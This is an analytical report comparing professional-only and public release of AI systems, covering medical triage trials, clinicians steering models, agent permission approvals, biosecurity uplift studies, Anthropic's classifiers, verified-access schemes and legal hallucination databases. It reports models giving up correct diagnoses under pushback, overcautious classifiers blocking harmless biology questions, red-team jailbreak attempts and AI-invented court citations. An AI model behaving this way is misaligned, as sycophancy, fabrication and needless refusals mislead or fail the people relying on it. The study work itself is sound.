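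It is harder to judge how much is lost after the AI answers. In the German trial, 73% of the people who read Ada's advice and 83% of those who read ChatGPT's kept their original choice, and some were right to do so. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) in earlier work, and its readers came fairly close to that, at 64.5%. This suggests that lay people can use clear advice reasonably well when it rests on complete information. People who are ill themselves and would rather not go to hospital may follow the same advice less often.

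### Tests of newer models

No published trial seems to have tested the models of late 2026 on lay users who make their own decisions. The newest studies use written cases or simulated people. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 benchmark of questions about breathing and the lungs, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Each figure is based on 50 answers, and the cases and scoring differ from those of the ChatGPT Health benchmark, so the lower rates don't show how much the technology has improved. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests how models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 advise people caring for someone else in conversations of up to five turns, but another AI model writes the carers' messages.

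Reviews do not fill the gap. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, included only four studies, all of tools that follow fixed rules and use no machine learning or language processing.

Some trials involve real patients, but usually with a professional close by. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. Comparing the first two groups is a good way to measure how much support lay users need. But the main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication, and every patient was about to see a specialist anyway.

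A Google chatbot also took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance. With only 98 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be up to about 3%. The physicians corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations, which nobody would do for a patient using the chatbot alone at home.

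## How reliable are trained users as a safeguard?

A company that releases an AI system only to professionals relies on them to catch the system's mistakes. The invented example of a million consultations assumed that experts catch 90% of serious errors. Studies of real doctors suggest that this figure is too high, and that experts help at least as much through what they tell the system as by catching its errors.

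### Why experts miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to scrutinize a machine's output too little, can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (2023) notes that even experienced radiologists are prone to this bias when AI helps them read mammograms.

Trained users skip checks partly because errors are rare. Suppose 1% of answers are seriously wrong and a proper check takes three minutes. A doctor who checks every answer then spends an average of five hours for each serious error she finds. After fifty good answers in a row, skipping the next check feels reasonable, and it usually does no harm. Lawyers have filed citations that an AI invented, although they could have looked up each case in minutes.

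Checks are harder to fit in when time is short. In a trial at Kenyan clinics, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). A three-minute check would take up more than a quarter of a visit that long.

Fluent output also hides the usual signs of a bad answer, such as hesitation or gaps in the reasoning. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless mole that an AI system classified as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A language model then justified the wrong diagnosis by pointing out that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so the explanation sounded medically plausible.

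### Doctors who received flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test of trained users, an experiment in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Researchers recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

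| Measure | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The second group's averages include its three cases with sound advice. If it did as well on those as the first group did, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

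The trial does not show that the doctors would have done better without AI. The first group had correct advice, so a doctor who rejected the flawed advice and worked alone would probably also have scored lower than that group. Part of the gap therefore comes from losing correct advice rather than from automation bias. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken it, though 20 hours clearly did not make them immune to flawed advice. Errors were also far more common than in a usable product. Some doctors may have grown suspicious after the first one, in which case each error would be more likely to mislead them if errors were rarer.

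*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found, as its title indicates, that doctors using a model became more accurate overall but also relied on it when they should not have. The 46 doctors made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions. Their invitation did not tell them that some of the model's answers or citations would be wrong.

Cardiologists did better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of Google's medical model AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified these hallucinations, and made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they missed.

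### Doctors and lay people in one study

No published trial seems to have given doctors and lay people the same flawed advice on the same cases. Xu and colleagues came closest in an August 2026 study in Nature Medicine. They tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians but gave the two groups different tasks. The lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI classified ten correctly. The physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph, with many possible answers.

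Lay people who read a language model's explanation became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 21.1 points less accurate when it was wrong. With only the AI's prediction and its confidence, they gained 8.6 points when it was right and lost 14.6 when it was wrong.

Because the AI was right five times out of six, the explanations still raised lay people's overall accuracy by 7.7 points, more than any other form of help. If the two effects stayed the same at other error rates, lay people would gain on average from any AI that was right more than 61% of the time. However, this average counts all errors equally, even though a single missed melanoma can be fatal and most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

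Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead author explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy was also too low to fall by 21 points, since without AI they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. Better evidence that experience protects people comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

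Results also depended on whether physicians saw the AI's answer and explanation before or after making their own diagnosis. Among physicians who got a language model's explanation, the share who were never right when the AI was wrong was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's output first, the largest increase for any form of help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. A hospital can build this step into its software, but few busy doctors would do it unprompted.

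### What happens in working clinics?

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried AI advice on tens of thousands of real patients. Its clinics rely mainly on clinical officers, non-physicians who may diagnose and prescribe independently after about three years of study. In 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic records that sent a visit's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice.

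In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians fully adopted the advice in 25 of those cases, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48.

Clinicians therefore stopped at most 42% of the harmful advice. The true share may be lower, because they made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all visits, so some of the 48 may have ignored the advice without noticing anything wrong. At a catch rate of 42%, the experts in the invented example would let 5,800 errors through instead of 1,000. However, the reviewers rated 78 of the 115 recommendations as minor safety concerns, and follow-up found that none of the bad advice had harmed a patient.

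In January 2025, Penda reversed the roles so that the software checked the clinician. The new version runs in the background and reviews the notes whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and, for a serious one, a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. During testing, clinicians started ignoring the red alerts because there were too many, so Penda raised the threshold for showing them.

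*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed visit records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. At follow-up, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

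The authors work for Penda, the county government and OpenAI, which makes the model, so they had an interest in a good result. The raters also worked from written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

The randomised trial with the 11-minute consultations, also at Penda, provides a stricter test. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the AI but was compatible with no benefit.

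An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Since it rated only 4.2% of the alerts unsafe, most of the unjustified decisions must have been ones where clinicians did not fully follow sound advice. Experts can trust a machine too little as well as too much, and a campaign that only tells them to be more sceptical could lead them to disregard more good advice.

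### When the expert misleads the model

Experts can also introduce errors into a model's answers. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 61 difficult published cases, using 21 versions that differed in how much they reasoned before answering. Each model answered first from the case alone, then again after reading a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and proposed next steps and being told to do its own analysis.

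When the clinician provided an expert list of diagnoses that contained the right one, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. All 21 versions improved, though partly because they could copy the answer. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, as an inexperienced clinician's might, the models included it 5.4 points less often than when they worked alone. The drop ranged from zero for one version of Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

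Of the clinician's suggested next steps that physicians had rated potentially fatal, the models also repeated an average of 32.1% in at least one of 20 runs. This kind of error is hard to catch because the doctor recognises her own plan in the answer and takes it for a second opinion.

Steering may help explain the Kenyan results. The clinics sent the clinicians' own notes to GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues found that the problems in the harmful advice were broadly similar to those already in the notes, and inappropriate medicines were the most common problem in both. They did not test for steering, but a clinician would naturally adopt bad advice that agreed with her existing plan.

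Arguing with the model is not a reliable remedy, because an expert who can easily correct a compliant model can just as easily talk it out of a right answer. GPT-4o always switched when it was wrong and the simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis, but it also switched 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a correct diagnosis in only 6–7% of such cases, but they accepted a correction in only 26–28% of the cases where they were wrong.

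Lopez and colleagues found that adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning restored most of the lost accuracy without reducing the benefit of expert input. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% and retained 73.1% of the helpful ones. The clinicians were simulated, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the percentages will have changed.

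Xu and colleagues recommend that the doctor commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. Lopez and colleagues recommend that a compliant model answer before it receives the doctor's diagnosis. A doctor can follow both recommendations by writing down her diagnosis, giving the model only the facts of the case, and then comparing the two answers. If they agree, that is some evidence for the diagnosis, because neither answer influenced the other.

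### Supervising an agent

An AI *agent* carries out tasks itself, such as editing files or running commands on the user's computer, so its user has to supervise actions as well as answers. The best data come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask permission before many of its actions, but users could approve everything automatically.

New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's account of Anthropic's research. By about 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%, Blockchain News reports. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop inspecting every step and instead watch the work and intervene when it goes wrong. They may also set harder tasks, which need more intervention. The figures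 do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

Approving each action separately offers less protection than it appears to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That would be sensible if nearly all requests were safe, so the company hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with routine approval wearing down attention.

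The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. The dangerous command could not damage anything of their own, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, a safeguard that fails 86% of the time with paid professionals is unlikely to protect people who cannot read the command.

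A florist might ask an agent to free some space on her laptop, and the agent might request permission to run a command that would delete her customer records. She can't check the command, so she can only approve it or abandon the task. Like a printed warning, the permission request protects her only if she understands it. A safer public version would confine the agent to folders she has chosen and keep deleted files for a month, so that she could recover from a mistake she couldn't have spotted.

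An untrained user could make better use of a plan in ordinary words, such as "delete all files older than two years", than of individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably a matter of taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that people do read plans and disagree with them.

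Users can also judge results in a subject they know. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices at the task reached it in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. When a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached verified success. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

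Expertise here meant knowledge of the task, not necessarily of programming. An accountant who has never programmed in Python could count as an expert if she specified the right bookkeeping rules and noticed when the program broke one. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. But the accountant would probably not notice if her working program also exposed her clients' data, and the success measure might not detect it either.

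The comparison between novices and experts has a weakness. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user may have looked like a novice because the session went badly.

### Which of the expert's jobs can a developer count on?

The evidence is strongest for supplying complete input, one of the four jobs experts do around a tool. Expert information improved every model Lopez and colleagues tested, and OpenEvidence missed fewer emergencies when it had the measurements doctors usually take. The main danger is that a doctor adds a mistaken theory to the facts.

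Checking is much less reliable. Experience helps, especially when doctors have already formed their own view, but in the only measurement from working clinics, they caught at most 42% of flawed answers. A developer whose risk analysis assumes a catch rate of 90% needs its own evidence, from professionals who see flawed answers about as rarely as they would in practice.

Experts seem better at recovering from errors, though few studies measured this directly. Reviewers found no patient harmed by the bad advice that entered the Kenyan records, and experts rescued more of the troubled programming sessions. But experts do not always act on good advice, as the Kenyan red alerts showed. None of the medical trials tested users' ability to choose suitable cases, because either the researchers chose the cases or the software ran on every visit.

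Releasing a tool only to professionals is therefore probably safer than releasing it to the public, but much of the protection comes from being able to examine the patient, read their record and see them again. A doctor who asks the same tool about her own chest pain outside the clinic still has her training but lacks most of these other protections.

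## How does public release change deliberate misuse?

The doctors, patients and schoolchildren in the studies so far all wanted a good result. Some users of a general AI model want to break into a company's network or make a poison. Methods for preventing use errors, such as clearer answers and better follow-up questions, don't stop these users and help them as much as anyone else.

Medical device makers can leave abnormal use out of their usability work because someone who wants to hurt people gains little from a glucose meter. Such a person may gain a great deal from a general AI model, so deliberate misuse can be a developer's main reason to restrict access, even if ordinary users handle the model well.

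The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A hospital's security engineer and an extortionist may both ask whether a flaw in the hospital's server would let an outsider take control. A developer can check who is asking if it releases the system only to professionals, but after a public release it has little more than the wording to judge the request by.

### More users, and different ones

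Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in 100,000 would use an AI model to do serious harm. A group of 5,000 vetted users would probably include nobody like that, while 100 million public users would include 1,000. Suppose also that 990 of these are novices and 10 are experts. If the model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, it adds about 0.9 successful attacks. If it raises an expert's chance from 20% to 30%, it adds one. The two groups add about the same number of successful attacks, even though the novices' chances rise tenfold and the experts' by half.

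People who are neither novices nor experts may gain the most from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that users with some university biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. The review recommends that developers report results separately for novices, intermediate users and experts.

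*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI help to experts matters more than help to novices and will become dangerous first. This is plausible because experts need less help to succeed. But a malicious expert with a genuine job might pass a developer's checks and get access without a public release, so a public release mostly adds novices and people with some training but no institution behind them.

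### How much does AI help novices?

Researchers call the improvement that AI gives a user *uplift*. They usually measure it against people who have only the internet.

The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), found little uplift from AI. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Half could use leading models from mid-2025 with the safety filters turned off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

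Participants with AI got further before failing than those without it, and more of them completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, but the data are compatible with anything from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

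Novices gained far more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so this comparison may favor the novices. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

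The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, as in the UK medical trial. For hazardous tasks, that gap offers some protection, but the protection will shrink as people learn to use the models or developers make them easier to use.

Chan and colleagues conclude that AI currently helps more with digital work than with physical work, where hands-on skill remains a barrier. They also cite an analysis arguing that trials like the one by Hong and colleagues overstate this barrier. Both trials used 2025 models, so their results probably understate what current models can do.

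A newer trial is too small to settle the matter. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection asked novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 9 of the 10 people with Beam and 8 of the 10 with Kimi K3 scored zero. The company concluded that neither model materially helps novices. But because only ten people used Beam and one of them scored above zero, the true share of novices who would make some progress with it could be as high as 39%. The trial also compared Beam only with Kimi K3, and Beam's advantage over an internet search may be different.

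The few participants who scored above zero matter more here than they would in a usability test, because if a model enables even one malicious novice in a thousand to cause an epidemic, it is dangerous even when the average score is low. Trials also cannot recruit actual attackers, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible to find.

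The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial to a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. That is well above the range of uplift that Hong and colleagues found plausible for mid-2025 models, so repeating the trial with current models would be informative.

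There is much less evidence on novice hackers. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed a single student with no hacking experience. Yet the best-known restricted release so far was restricted because of the model's hacking ability.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company gave access to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in credits to use the model for defence. Anthropic did not plan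 to release the model to the public, and wanted better safeguards before releasing others as capable.

Some critics thought the company was exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a weakness in software (*vulnerability discovery*) from working out how to use a known weakness in an attack (*exploit development*).

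Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had found the two models roughly equal because they used tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

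It was less clear how much Mythos Preview improved the discovery of flaws. Compared with their 2025 level, 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also funded a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

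On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the new safeguards as robust enough. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the decisive tests finished within that week.

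Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to the vetted organisations. In the public version, separate AI systems called *classifiers* check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When they detect one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. This is a protective measure in the terms of the device standards.

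Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had set them to be cautious, so they also caught harmless requests, and they blocked most questions about biology and chemistry. If they are triggered in 5% of sessions and one session in 100,000 is malicious, as in the invented example, they interrupt about 5,000 legitimate sessions for each malicious one. Passing those requests to a fairly capable model disrupts users less than refusing them would.

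The people such a safeguard has to stop will keep trying to get around it, so a usability test can't show whether it works. Anthropic therefore paid outsiders to attack it. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no *universal jailbreak*, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent these techniques completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can notice them in time. To help it do so, it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

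Anthropic temporarily suspended both versions after the launch and then restored them, following action by the US government. It has since released newer versions and still reserves the less restricted ones for vetted users.

### Checking who is asking

Anthropic and OpenAI now both run *verified-access schemes*, which relax a model's safeguards for users whose identity and work the company has checked.

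| Scheme | Who can qualify | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from several general models, for defensive work such as malware analysis |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised security models, for work such as authorised test attacks |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | The lowest of three levels of reduced blocking for security work |
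| Anthropic Red Team and Specialized Access | Organisations | The two higher levels |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | General models for approved biology research |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Institutions | OpenAI's most capable model for the life sciences |

Companies use these schemes to check who applicants are, who they work for and what they intend to do, whereas a medical licence mainly shows that a doctor is competent. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also considers whether somebody could divert the capabilities or force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the highest level.

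The companies also try to keep outsiders from using approved accounts. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to sign in with secure methods and own a physical security key, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass a government ID check. Even after approval, the usual safeguards apply until someone turns on the relaxed ones. Customers may not build products for other people that use the relaxed safeguards, because that would open a professional-only release to the public.

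Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic keeps data from most participants so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. OpenAI leaves part of the monitoring to the customer. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to name someone to watch for insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion.

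An employee with legitimate access and bad intentions is the hardest person to stop. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, which makes a model's own safeguards less effective. Verification makes such a person easier to trace afterwards, but that deters only people who worry about being caught.

### Objections to restricting access

Restriction also keeps useful tools from defenders. Anthropic says its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. A small software company outside the project could not use the same model to search its own code. Even defenders who used public models often met refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In biology, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says Fable models still block professional questions about drug development.

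Anthropic answers that anyone can still use its public models to review code, find flaws in their own software and fix them. Epoch AI's review partly supports this, since older models were already good at finding flaws. But it also found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, apparently because it could confirm a flaw by writing a working exploit. The ability that makes the model dangerous therefore also saves defenders time, and a filter that blocks exploits removes that benefit along with the danger.

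Verification also favours large institutions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user on OpenAI's forum complained that researchers in small laboratories often pay for personal accounts and cannot get institutional ones. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI acknowledges "high friction for some researchers" in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

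The companies have done more about this in cybersecurity than in biology. Independent security researchers can apply for the lowest levels of access, and Anthropic offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. OpenAI's biology schemes in the table have no route for individuals, and small laboratories would struggle to meet some of their conditions, such as separating duties among staff to guard against insiders.

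The most serious objection is that restricting access delays misuse by only a few months. Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't filter requests or monitor use. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Removing dangerous knowledge before release may not help for long either. Chan and colleagues describe a biological model whose developers left out data on viruses that infect humans. Other researchers partly restored the missing ability with further training.

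Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* argues for equipping defenders before that happens. A few months can help defenders a lot, because once an organisation installs a fix, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw there, whichever model they use. But the benefit depends on how many organisations install the fix in time.

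A delay probably helps less in biology, because the human body can't be patched like software. Governments and companies could still use the time to strengthen other barriers, such as the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, which apply whichever AI model the customer used. Chan and colleagues warn that these checks need improvement, because many look for similarity to known hazards and may miss a dangerous sequence that AI has redesigned.

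## What do failure records show about expert and public use?

Many rare errors appear only after release, when far more people use a product than tested it. To compare expert and public use, developers and regulators need records of who the user was, what went wrong, and how often the product was used, which existing records cover least well.

### Reports about medical devices

US medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) lists failure, malfunction, poor design, manufacture, labelling and user error as possible causes. A manufacturer must therefore report a death even if it happened because the patient pressed the wrong button. It generally has 30 days to report after any of its employees learns of the event.

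Hospitals and nursing homes have reporting duties too, but doctors' offices and school nurses' offices do not. According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, patients and consumers report voluntarily. A hospital must tell both FDA and the manufacturer if an infusion pump kills a patient, but if the same pump kills someone at home, the death enters the record only if a relative or a doctor suspects the pump and contacts one of them. Under these rules, the records probably cover professional use more fully than home use.

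Failure records also miss most close calls. A malfunction that hurts nobody is still reportable if it would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. But a device that works as designed has not malfunctioned, so when a man misreads his glucose meter and notices in time, his mistake goes unrecorded, even though it may be the best warning of a fatal one.

FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a report can include the outcome, the location, a written account of the event, and codes for the device problem and the patient's injury. It can also state who was operating the device, whether this was its first use, and whether the reporter is a health professional. The public version omits any field the reporter leaves blank.

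FDA warns against using its database of medical device reports to calculate rates or compare devices. Many events go unreported, the link between the device and the harm may be unverified, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. If it held a hundred reports from homes and fifty from hospitals, home use could be more dangerous or just more common.

The cause given in a report can also be misleading. The manufacturer writes its own account and may have an interest in blaming the user. In a report on the infusion-line mistake described earlier, for instance, the manufacturer could blame the user rather than a confusing screen. Lay users are especially easy to blame because they seldom have a colleague who saw what happened.

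### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Unlike most records of AI failures, it shows what kind of person relied on the AI. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Most of the rest involved experts, judges or prosecutors. An updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives almost the same split for April 2026: 803 of 1,345 incidents involved self-represented people and 509 involved lawyers.

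In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers used ChatGPT because they had trouble finding federal cases through their limited research subscription. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

People without lawyers often have less chance of noticing invented cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can make cases up. Lawyers have the training and a professional duty to check, so each lawyer entry in the failure database records a failure of the safeguard that a professional-only release relies on. Vaquill found that 117 of the lawyer entries named a tool, and that roughly 30 to 40 of these named a specialist legal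 product. In most of the entries that didn't name a tool, nobody had established which one the lawyer used.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records only errors that a court noticed. It includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material and discussed the use of AI more than in passing. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits invented citations that everyone overlooked and those that a lawyer deleted before filing.

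The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. Some of it may instead reflect delays in finding cases, because he is still finding older ones. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but the fourth-quarter count is only 117, so at least 33 of the additions were apparently from earlier quarters.

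### Why 59% is not an error rate

To compare lawyers and self-represented people, we need to know how many filings each group writes with AI. Stanford researchers have estimated this for some state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, 72% of complaints by self-represented people showed signs of AI in 2026, compared with about a third of those filed by lawyers (Focal News, *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged*, 2026).

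The other missing number is the size of each group. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the self-represented share of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, rose from a long-term average of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. Based on that share and the Santa Clara figures, self-represented people have about three and a half times as many database entries per AI-assisted case as lawyers. But the database also covers state courts, where more people represent themselves. If they brought half of all cases, their rate would be about 30% lower than the lawyers', and if they brought about 41%, the two rates would be equal.

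This calculation is rough because it applies one county's AI use to the whole country and treats every case as one filing. Lawyers may file many more documents per case, which would lower their rate per document. Still, the same 885 and 587 entries could occur whichever group was more careful.

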